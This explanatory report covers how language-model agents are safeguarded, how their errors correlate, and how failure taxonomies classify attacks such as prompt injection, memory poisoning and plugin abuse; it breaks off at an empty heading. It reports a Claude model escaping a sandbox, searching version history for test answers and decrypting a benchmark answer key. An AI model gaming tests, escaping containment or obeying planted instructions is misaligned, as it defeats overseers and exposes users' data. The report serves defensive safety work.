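# Designing safeguards around the ways language models fail

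## What are the safeguards on a language model, and what do they guard against?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm from the model less likely or less severe. Training builds some safeguards into the model itself. Others are ordinary software around it, such as a filter on its answers or a limit on which files it can open. Some are people, such as an employee who reads a proposed action and decides whether to allow it. Companies usually use several safeguards together because each one sometimes fails. How much each can achieve depends on how the model works, so that comes first.

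### How a model turns text into action

Models read and write in tokens, which OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage* defines as chunks of text that in English range from one character to one word. For any stretch of text, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. *Natural Language Processing*, a set of university lecture slides by Durrett, gives the example "I want to ...", which "eat", "swim" and even "shovel" could complete, some more probably than others. Software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This process, called *sampling*, is why the same question can get different answers. Refusals are sampled too. If a model declines a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, training has made an answer improbable without giving the model a rule against it, so somebody who asks often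 enough may still get one.

In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through a language model, which learns to predict what comes next. The result is a base model, which continues documents, so it may well follow a question with more questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers have the model complete the "Assistant" turns of a dialogue, as Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes, and then train it further on how those turns should go. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a typical recipe. The model first imitates a small, high-quality set of ideal answers. People then compare alternative answers, and a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which answer a person would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model towards text that the second scores highly. The field calls this *reinforcement learning from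 human feedback*.

Refusals come from the same process. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe adversarial training, in which developers write attacks meant to draw harmful answers out of a model and then train it to decline. They distinguish this from removing dangerous material before pre-training so that the model never learns it. A model trained to refuse may still have the dangerous knowledge.

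An *agent* is a language model in a loop with tools, so that its output becomes actions such as commands, messages and changes to files. The software that runs the loop is the *harness*. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user wants a diagram added to a project's documentation. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model writes either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The model never touches the files itself. When it requests a tool call, the harness runs the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of calls before the model writes its final message.

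The model receives everything that bears on the task as one sequence of text. The harness labels each item with a role, and the roles are ranked (system, developer, user, assistant) so that the operator's instructions should outweigh the user's. But the model follows this ranking only as far as it has been trained to. NIST traces many of the security holes in such applications to instructions and data sharing a channel. Even the limits on the agent are partly text. Bolin describes a message that Codex inserts near the start of the prompt, listing which folders the model may write to and when it should ask the user for permission. A separate isolated environment, the sandbox, actually stops forbidden commands. The Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool, so tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

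### Where the harm starts

In Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, the company's engineers sort the risks of agents into three sources.

Users can cause harm deliberately or through carelessness. A careless user might tell a coding agent to switch off a check because they are tired of it failing, or run a destructive command without understanding it. Another threat from users is the *jailbreak*, which is input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

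Safeguards also guard against misbehaviour that nobody asked for. An agent tidying a shared drive might delete a folder of drafts that a colleague still needed. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. Its engineers expect better models to make fewer obvious mistakes, but also to find more routes around restrictions "nobody thought to write down".

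Outside attackers are the remaining source. They can attack the software around the agent by conventional means, or they can use *prompt injection*: instructions planted in content that a model processes, which it follows as if its user or operator had given them. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, has a homely example. An email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions, and the recipient's email agent obediently collects sensitive messages from the inbox and forwards them to the attacker. (The Forum and NIST also speak of "direct" prompt injection, where the user types the attack. For agents the planted kind is the special problem, since the user is then the victim.)

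A single attack can combine different sources of risk. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, in a controlled exercise, tricked a colleague into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine set-up work. One step was to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. The attack came from outside, but an honest user entered the prompt, and the engineers concede that their model-level defences had nothing anomalous to catch. They add that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

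### One request through the layers

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to read the week's supplier emails, enter the invoices in a budget spreadsheet and reply to anyone still waiting for an answer. One of the emails, from a stranger, contains a hidden instruction to forward the manager's recent emails.

The first layer is the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the operator places ahead of everything else. The operator might use it to tell the model to treat the contents of emails as information and never as orders. This makes the model less likely to obey an email but can't guarantee that it won't, because the email comes later in the same text and only the model's training gives the operator's instructions more weight than the sender's.

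Trained refusal also affects what a model tends to do. The manager's request is harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse it, though it would have one if the manager had asked for a forged invoice. Some developers also train models to prioritize system prompt instructions over conflicting ones from users and third parties. That training may lead the model to ignore the stranger's line, but it may also fail to do so.

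*Classifiers* are separate models or rules that label text or actions as allowed or not. An input classifier can examine the email before the main model processes it, and an output classifier can examine the reply or proposed action before anything is sent. Anthropic counts classifiers among the defences that shape what an agent tends to do, because they are probabilistic. But a classifier with the power to block can also stop an action outright. If it flags the forwarding, the forwarding stops regardless of what the main model outputs, though the classifier may miss the next attempt.

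*Tool permissions* limit what the model is able to do, not just what it will probably do. If the operator allows outgoing mail only to approved recipients, the correspondence cannot go to the stranger, whatever the model writes. The Frontier Model Forum suggests this limit, along with processing mail only from trusted senders or opening only part of the inbox. Security engineers call the general rule *least privilege*, which means granting only the access that the present task needs. Such limits can also block legitimate work, such as a reply to a new supplier who hasn't been approved yet.

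The *sandbox* limits ability too, by restricting which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. Passwords that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it. But the sandbox may not help at all here, since sending mail is part of the agent's job and the stolen messages would leave by a permitted route. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes more generally that sandboxes are poorly suited to applications in which the agent has to act directly on the world.

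*Monitoring* means watching inputs, outputs and actions for signs of trouble. It doesn't by itself change the model's tendencies or abilities, but it gives the operator a chance to step in. Its value depends on whether a person or program can halt the run in time. Reading the logs afterwards may reveal little. Anthropic points out that when a poisoned document has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows a successful, authorised call.

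Last, the harness can pause and ask the manager to approve each outgoing message. In principle, this limits the model's ability, because it can't send anything without approval. In practice, the protection depends on how carefully the manager is still reading by the fortieth request of the day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of "automation bias", the habit of trusting a system's output more than it deserves.

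Limits on ability work regardless of why something went wrong. A rule on recipients works the same way against a malicious user, a model's mistake and a planted instruction. It also caps what engineers call the *blast radius*, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. This is a good reason to follow Anthropic's advice to build the hard boundaries first and then steer the model inside them. Steering is still necessary because an agent needs some access to be useful, and only tendency and oversight can prevent harm within that access.

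### Counting attacks and errors

Engineers test how well the layers hold by *red-teaming*, which means attacking or provoking a system, with permission, to find its failures before others do. The usual result is an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker's aim is met. These two rates can differ greatly, because an attacker may make many attempts at one task. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that prompt injection still succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten tries. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the defence.

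Repetition alone accounts for much of that gap. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 9.5% for *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 100. The measured figure is lower, perhaps because every attempt fails on some of the tasks. We can't judge safety well from a success rate per attempt unless we know how many attempts an attacker can make.

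A classifier can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a harmless item that it blocks, and a *false negative* is a harmful one that it lets through. Anthropic reports both rates for "auto mode", a classifier in its coding agent that approves or blocks commands in the user's place. It blocks roughly 0.4% of benign commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions. Because benign commands are far more common, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. If an agent issues 10,000 benign commands and 10 overeager ones, the classifier blocks about 40 benign commands and 8 overeager ones, so five out of six alarms are false. Developers can usually reduce one kind of error by moving the threshold, but this increases the other, and they can't eliminate both.

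The case for layering safeguards is that one can catch what another misses. Bengio and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes line up. Two layers that each miss 17% of harmful actions would together miss about 3%, but only if their misses are independent. Layers that judge the same text may well miss the same actions. The pasted prompt in Anthropic's exercise got past the model's training because it looked like honest work from an honest user, and it would have looked the same to a second layer that read the text. A block on outgoing traffic would have stopped it regardless of how the prompt read.

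### Which layers assume a person?

Several of these layers are older than language models. A system prompt resembles an employer's written policy for staff, and it relies on a reader who can tell the employer's instructions from a stranger's. Approval prompts rely on a reviewer with the time and knowledge to judge each step. For agents that work in parallel and influence one another, the Frontier Model Forum considers review of every output impractical, and it worries that prompts people click through create an "illusion of oversight". It has similar doubts about monitoring built around actions that a human starts, and about the standard systems for logging in and granting access, whose designers assumed predictable software acting for one identifiable person or machine. A sandbox, by contrast, blocks a forbidden connection in the same way whether a clerk, a script or a model attempts it.

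We need to know how a model's failures differ from a person's to tell which of the layers assume a human-like operator, and which of those still work without one.

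## How do language models fail differently from people?

Many controls in hospitals, banks and casinos fit the mistakes people make. Casinos rotate dealers because people make more mistakes when they do one job for too long. Surgical staff mark the limb before an operation and count the instruments so that none are left inside the patient. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders give these examples in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), an essay in IEEE Spectrum. They argue that language models need new controls because they make different kinds of mistakes.

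People tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge, and those mistakes cluster, so someone who makes one calculus mistake has probably made others. They err more when tired or distracted, and somebody who is bad at calculus will often admit it when asked. A supervisor can use these patterns to decide what to check. The essay argues that language models offer few such clues. Their errors come at seemingly random moments and on any subject, in the same confident wording as their correct answers. A model might be as likely to claim that cabbages eat goats as to make a calculus mistake. So a company that wants business advice from a model has to be sure both that it can identify what makes a product profitable and that it won't "forget what money is".

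Schneier and Sanders propose two remedies. One is to make models' errors more like human ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback already rewards answers that people like, and developers could use similar training to penalise a baffling mistake more heavily than an understandable one. The other is to build new correction systems for the errors that models make. For example, an operator can ask a model the same question ten times in slightly different words and combine the answers, whereas a person would lose patience.

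Controls built for people also assume that staff fear punishment, that colleagues make different mistakes from one another, that nobody can work very fast or keep trying forever, that each account belongs to one person, and that everyone roughly agrees on what is off limits. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions on models much more thoroughly than others.

### Fear of punishment

An employee knows beforehand that they may lose their job or licence if they leak customer records. A model has no salary to lose, and although its developer can retrain it and its operator can withdraw its access, these steps usually come after the harm. A new conversation also contains no record of an earlier reprimand unless somebody adds it to the prompt.

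Training is the nearest thing to a sanction for a language model, since it makes penalised behaviour less likely in future. But training changes the model's behaviour in advance, whereas deterrence works on somebody who weighs the consequences at the time. A threat in the prompt is only more text, and its effect is hard to predict. Schneier and Sanders mention researchers who tested whether models do better when offered cash or threatened with death, but don't give the results. The evidence is thin, so it would be unwise to rely on deterring the model. Sanctions may still deter the people who deploy or misuse it, since they have something to lose.

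### Knowing when one is wrong

A junior accountant who is unsure of an entry will often flag it, and reviewers start much of their work from these flags. Coding agents rarely raise them when they should, according to *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026). Cuadron and Gupta, two Amazon researchers, turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. An agent received each request in a fresh conversation, changed the code, ran any tests it chose and submitted the work. Hidden tests graded each submission, but the agent never saw the grade. The next request built on the existing code, even if it was wrong.

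Ten agents took part, including ones running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On average they completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the chains ended with every test passing. The main problem was mistakes that nobody had flagged. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from clean code. Agents submitted work when it passed the tests they had written themselves, but passing those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. The quality of the agents' code mattered less, since they built on their own verified work almost as well as on work by human developers.

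Cuadron and Gupta also had each of the ten models review finished code without knowing who wrote it. Half of the samples were correct, so guessing would have scored 50%. The models scored 53%. Seven were lenient and accepted 77–95% of the wrong samples. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. No human developers took the same test, so we don't know how well they would have done. But an agent's report that its work is finished is poor evidence that the work is right.

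An external check doesn't depend on the agent doubting its own work. Telling agents only that verification had failed, and allowing them one attempt at repair, raised average chain completion from 51% to 59%. For the two models tested this way, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare failure message. Wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 percentage points.

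### Errors that cluster in unexpected places

The claim that model errors scatter evenly has less support, because some requests are hard for every model. In the BOBA experiment, all ten agents completed the same 16% of chains on their first attempt, and all ten failed another 16%. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of chains that all ten completed or all ten failed would have been less than one.

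A supervisor's sense of what is difficult is a weak guide to where a language model will fail, so finding its weak spots takes testing. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority answer counted as correct. All nine models were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. There was a definite pattern in the wrong answers on those 51 pairs, about half of which were false reports of a contradiction. But the pairs that divided the models matched the pairs that divided people only loosely, with a correlation of 0.3, and the models' errors also overlapped heavily on pairs that people found easy.

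Disagreement between models can be a useful warning sign. The nine models were right 91% of the time when they all gave the same answer, but the majority answer was right only 63% of the time when at least one model dissented. This gives some support for collecting several answers and comparing them.

Human errors also cluster in time, which is why casinos rotate dealers. Cuadron and Gupta found a steadier risk in agents, which failed 3–6% of requests at each step and didn't improve as the chain went on. If an agent fails 4.5% of the time, its chance of completing 20 requests without a failure is 0.955²⁰, or about 40%. The agents actually did so in 39% of attempts. Replacing the model with a fresh copy wouldn't help, since every request already started with one.

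### Colleagues who make different mistakes

Independence matters as much for reviewers as for layers of safeguards. Suppose two reviewers each miss 5% of faults. If their misses are independent, 5% of 5% of faults get past both, which is 0.25%, or 25 in 10,000. But if the second reviewer misses 60% of the faults the first one missed, 3% get past both, or 300 in 10,000. That is twelve times as many, even though each reviewer still misses only 5% of faults overall.

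There is good evidence that language models overlap in this way. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. (This 60% is a different quantity from the 60% in the example. It measures how often two wrong answers match, not how often both models are wrong.) Overlap was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models even when they shared neither.

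Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance alone. The measure is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. It is 0 for models that are no more alike than chance and 1 for models that agree completely. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate bands.

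Newer models' errors also overlap strongly. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases where the right choice was known. The models, which come from three different companies, were right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

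A correlation like this can go straight into the two-reviewer example. If each reviewer misses a share *p* of faults and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, both miss *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). For *p* = 5% the formula gives:

| Correlation | Source of the correlation | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent reviewers | 5% | 0.25% |
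| 0.21 | Ten judges built from five smaller models (Hossain and colleagues) | 25% | 1.2% |
| 0.39 | Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 42% | 2.1% |
| 0.56 | Three leading models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 58% | 2.9% |

So the 60% in the example is close to what the leading models would give if they overlap as much when looking for faults as when comparing answers, an assumption that may well not hold.

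Faulty answer keys could also explain some of the overlap. When the key is wrong, good models give the same correct answer and are all marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label noise by randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels, and the correlation barely changed. But they report this for the smaller models, which were wrong more than a third of the time. For models that are wrong 8% of the time, a few bad labels could account for a large share of the errors. Their correlation of 0.56 may therefore be somewhat too high.

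#### Can more reviewers make up for it?

Statisticians treat a panel of *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ* as equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. For Kohli's nine judges, this gives 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

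A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the votes didn't show which model was right. Models that were wrong had chosen the same wrong option 87% of the time.

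Human colleagues' errors aren't independent either. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on three sets of questions, while the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the same annotators' majority vote determined which answers counted as correct. The gap is larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

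More varied judges help, up to a point. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Adding five of the smaller models to a panel of six leading ones raised its value from 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three leading models from different companies. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. A judge that makes different errors is useful only if it is also accurate enough. Judges with different designs can also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one judging model of another kind.

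Few experiments test whether different models miss the same faults when they review work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Claude then reviewed them in fresh sessions. Two Claude reviews together found 42.7% of the errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7%. Song's counts imply that GPT-5.4 missed 69% of the errors Claude had missed, compared with the 57% expected if their misses were independent. This overlap is much milder than in the table, partly because both reviewers missed more than half of the errors. The mixed pair may also have found more errors than the Claude pair just because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer, since two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. Song warns that some of the Claude records can't be checked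 against raw output.

The benefit of review also depends on how thoroughly the model that wrote the draft has already checked it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude and Codex review their own drafts and each other's. Self-review had opposite effects for the two models, and the most likely explanation is that Claude had already caught most of what a reviewer could find. Some reviews replaced correct logic with faulty logic.

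Nobody has established why language models make similar errors. Shared training data is an obvious possible cause. Hossain and colleagues tested one other, reinforcement learning on preferences, by training three small models that way. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly.

### Speed, patience and identity

An attacker can use a program to make a hundred attempts on a model for little money, whereas a burglar who tries every door in a street gets tired and attracts attention. The Gray Swan results in the previous section show how much repetition helps attackers. Defenders can use it too. In the BOBA experiment, at least one of eight attempts completed the chain 71% of the time, compared with 51% for a single attempt. But more attempts only help someone who can tell when one has worked, such as a developer with good tests or an attacker waiting to receive a password.

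Models also work faster than people can supervise them. A typical chain of 20 requests took between 182 and 739 model calls, depending on the model. A manager who had to approve each step would soon stop reading.

Many controls depend on each account belonging to one person. A bank that wants two people to approve a large payment gives them separate logins, which works because two logins mean two judgements. Two sessions of the same model can also have separate logins, but they have the same training. Song found that two sessions of one model shared 52–62% of their findings, while sessions of different models shared 37–46%. If an agent works under its user's login, nobody can tell from the record which of them did what, and cutting off the agent also cuts off the user. Anthropic gives each session of its Cowork agent a separate, limited credential that can be revoked while the user keeps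 working. It also warns that if an agent delegates to a helper agent and trusts the helper's report more than outside text because it comes from "us", an attacker who compromises the helper gains that extra trust.

### A shared sense of what is off limits

A manager who tells an employee to cut travel costs doesn't need to add that forging receipts is forbidden. Workplace rules can be short because people infer the unstated ones, mostly in the same way. Models infer many of these rules too, but not reliably. Anthropic reports that one Claude model identified the benchmark it was being tested on and decrypted the answer key. A later section covers such workarounds.

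The gaps are usually more ordinary than this. Nine of Cuadron and Gupta's ten agents failed most often because they broke something the request hadn't mentioned. In 23–43% of attempts, depending on the model, a later change broke a test that had passed before, usually one for the agent's own earlier work. Human programmers also break things by accident, and these agents may have lacked skill more than a sense of limits. Either way, an explicit requirement that all the old tests still pass would catch breakage that an unwritten expectation didn't prevent.

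### How models resemble people

Schneier and Sanders also point to several ways in which models fail like people. Small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's answer, and pollsters see the same in people. Models favour words common in their training data, perhaps in the way that people reach for whatever comes to mind first. Some models lose track in the middle of long documents. Many jailbreaks resemble ordinary confidence tricks, such as pretending to be somebody else or saying that the request is only a joke.

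Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers, and each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Human interviewers show a similar bias, preferring candidates who have the same skills as they do.

These similarities are a reason to try some controls designed for people before inventing new ones. Pollsters deal with the effects of wording by asking the same question in several ways, much as Schneier and Sanders suggest for models. This can average out an error that depends on the phrasing, but it can't correct one that the model makes however the question is phrased. When Kohli reworded the prompt or reversed the order of the answer options, the nine models were still worth about 2.2 votes. Having them reason step by step lowered this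 to 1.9.

Safeguards against confidence tricks carry over better from people to models. Companies that worry about fraud tell staff to confirm any unusual payment by phoning a number already on file. The rule works even when the request is convincing, so it matters little whether the request fools a clerk or a model. The pasted prompt in Anthropic's exercise would probably have fooled a contractor too. But a manager can't judge what will fool a model by imagining what would fool a clerk. Schneier and Sanders describe a trick that they say no human would fall for, in which researchers got a model to answer dangerous questions by drawing the words with keyboard symbols.

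## How are the failures of language models classified?

A failure mode is a distinct way a system goes wrong, named so that people can look for it and test for it. A taxonomy sorts failure modes into an organised list. Models and people fail differently, so a list of human errors would leave out many model failures. Several organisations have therefore drawn up new lists for models.

Shared names help teams notice that they have the same problem. If one company's engineers report "the assistant got fooled by an email" and another's report "unexpected outgoing mail", nobody will count the two incidents together or reuse the fix. Testers can also compare a list of failure categories with their tests to find what they haven't tried. A label can lead engineers to a control, but only if the failures that share the label also share a remedy.

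### How Microsoft built its list

Microsoft's AI Red Team published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. Bryan, Severi and colleagues, in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, call their method a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers have used FMEA since the late 1940s, first on military equipment and later on products such as cars and medical devices. For an email assistant, the usual steps would be:

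1. Divide the system into parts and write down what each part should do. The parts might include a memory, a file search and a function that sends mail.
2. List the ways each part could fail. The send function might send a file to the wrong person.
3. Trace the effects. A competitor might learn the price in a sealed bid.
4. List the possible causes, and the controls that already prevent or reveal the failure.
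5. Rate the failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings.
6. Change the design to deal with the worst failures, and rate them again.

If a team rates the misdirected file 9, 3 and 8, it scores 9 × 3 × 8 = 216. A reply in the wrong tone, rated 3, 6 and 2, scores 36. These scores are a rough guide to priorities, and likelihood is especially hard to rate when somebody may cause the failure on purpose. An attacker who knows about a flaw could trigger it with every message, even if ordinary mail triggers it only once in 10,000 messages.

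Bryan and colleagues interviewed outside developers, consulted teams across Microsoft and settled on five abilities that agents tend to have: making decisions on their own, observing their surroundings, acting on them, remembering things and working with other agents. The team then attacked existing systems, reviewed code and studied research on future designs to find ways agents could fail. For each failure they recorded a description, its possible effects, the systems where it is likely and a sample scenario. They didn't score the failures, so a team that adopts the taxonomy has to do its own rating. This makes sense because the effects depend on how and where a company uses its agent.

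The 2025 taxonomy has 27 entries. Ten are "novel" failures, which occur only in agents. For example, an attacker might add ten agents to a group that decides by vote and tell them all to vote the same way, or an agent that adds records to a database might delete old ones when it runs short of space. The other 17 are "existing" failures, such as hallucination, bias and wrongly set permissions, which also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents. The taxonomy also separates security failures, which compromise the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which harm users or society.

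Memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets a malicious instruction into an agent's memory, is one of the existing failures that agents make worse. Bryan and colleagues tested it on an email assistant built on GPT-4o. They planted an instruction in one email, which the assistant stored, and then sent ten ordinary emails about internal code. The assistant forwarded four of the ten to the attacker's address and replied to the other six without checking its memory. When the researchers changed the system prompt to encourage it to check, the attack succeeded over 80% of the time. The test was small, but it shows how a change that makes an assistant more useful can also make an attack on it more reliable.

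### What a year of red-teaming added

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, from June 2026, adds seven categories.

Two of them concern the components that agents install. In *agentic supply chain compromise*, a plugin, prompt template or other outside component contains ordinary-language instructions that change what the agent does. A scanner that looks only for malicious code, as delivered in conventional supply chain attacks, would miss these instructions. *Plugin abuse* exploits the protocols that connect agents to tools, especially the Model Context Protocol (MCP), now the usual standard. Each tool comes with a description of how to use it, which the model reads. An attacker who controls one tool can put instructions in its description, or use the tool to override the behaviour of trusted tools.

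*Goal hijacking* and *session context contamination* steer an agent without an obvious break from its task. In goal hijacking, the attacker's instructions look like part of the job but replace the agent's goal. An agent looking for the cheapest supplier might instead look for reasons to choose a particular one. In session context contamination, an attacker introduces material early in a long session that biases the agent's later reasoning, and no single step looks suspicious enough to trigger a safety control.

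In *inter-agent trust escalation*, a compromised agent claims an identity or permissions that it doesn't have, and the agent coordinating it accepts the claim without checking. *Visual attacks* target computer-use agents, which operate a screen much as a person does. The attacker might hide instructions in text too small for people to read, or in a part of the page outside the visible window.

The last addition, *capability disclosure*, occurs when an agent reveals details such as its tools, the structure of its system prompt or the rules for when it asks for approval. These leaks help an attacker plan the next step, whereas similar leaks from a chatbot are mostly embarrassing.

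Some of these additions reflect changes in the software people use. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents, launched in January 2026. An audit shortly afterwards found 512 vulnerabilities, and its plugin marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins, some of which posed as trading bots and stole credentials. Security databases gained 99 entries for MCP-related software in 2025. Computer-use agents also moved from research into products.

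Other additions came from twelve months of attacks by Microsoft's red team on deployed agents. Many of the most damaging attacks relied on details of the system's design, and testers often got these details just by asking the agent. Contaminated sessions were hard to detect because most systems had no way to analyse behaviour across a whole session. Testers often combined prompt injection with memory poisoning, so that a single successful injection also affected later sessions. The failure they exploited most consistently, bypassing human approval, was already in the 2025 taxonomy.

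Microsoft describes these frequencies as "high" or "very high" and gives no number of systems or attempts. It says the findings disproved some of its 2025 predictions, but doesn't specify which. The findings are good evidence that the failures occur in real products, but weak evidence of how common they are.

### What other schemes classify

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) released the latest edition in August, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order. Prompt injection comes first, followed by sensitive information disclosure. Excessive agency, which means that the application has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than it should, is third. Supply chain risks are fourth and the poisoning of data or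 models is fifth. Unbounded consumption, which means that users can run up unlimited computing costs, is sixth, and misinformation is seventh. The last three are the exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in embeddings (the lists of numbers that applications use to search text by meaning) and improper handling of the model's output.

OWASP also published a list for agents in December 2025. According to NeuralTrust, a security firm, it includes goal hijacking, supply chain attacks, cascading failures and rogue agents. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* also lists unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents and the exploitation of people's trust in them. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* includes the remaining two entries, the misuse of tools and the abuse of identities and privileges.

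ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, is a catalogue of attackers' techniques. It groups them by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as getting into a system or getting data out. ATLAS grew from a "threat matrix" that Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations drew up in 2020.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies whole attacks. OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a catalogue entry on the NIST taxonomy, lists what the taxonomy covers: the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning* describes the guidance as intended for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems.

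| Scheme | Latest edition | What it classifies | Intended users | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | June 2026 | Ways an agent can fail | Engineers, security and safety testers, risk managers | Failures of the underlying model that agents don't change |
| OWASP | August 2026 (models), December 2025 (agents) | The most serious risks to an application | Developers, software architects, security teams | Risks outside the top ten |
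| MITRE ATLAS | Updated continually | Attackers' techniques | Security analysts | Harm without an attacker |
| NIST | March 2025 | Attacks, by several properties | People who build, evaluate or govern AI systems | Harm without an attacker |

### One forwarded file, three labels

Suppose a building firm has an email assistant that can read its estimator's inbox, search the firm's files and send mail. A stranger emails what looks like a routine question about an old project, but the message contains a hidden instruction. The assistant finds the price file for a sealed bid and forwards it to the stranger.

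In Microsoft's taxonomy, this would probably count as "cross-domain prompt injection", which means instructions planted in outside content. Bryan and colleagues recommend trusting outside sources less and helping the model distinguish data from instructions. The firm might therefore have its software mark every incoming message as untrusted before the model reads it.

On OWASP's list for language models, the same incident could count as excessive agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP advises reducing this risk by limiting the number of tools, what each tool can do and its permissions. The firm would then ask why an assistant that answers routine questions can open the bid folder, and might remove that access.

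Under NIST's scheme, the analyst describes the attacker. In this case, the attacker struck after deployment, wanted confidential data, may have known little about the assistant, and needed only to be able to send an email. This description would draw the firm's attention to who can put text in front of the model, and the firm might then limit the assistant to mail from known contacts.

These controls fail in different circumstances. Marking text as untrusted may not stop the model from obeying a convincing instruction in it. A rule about known contacts won't help if the attacker has broken into a client's account. Removing access to the bid folder works in both cases, but then the assistant can't help with bids. A firm that picks one label and fixes only the weakness it identifies may leave the others in place.

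### Where categories overlap

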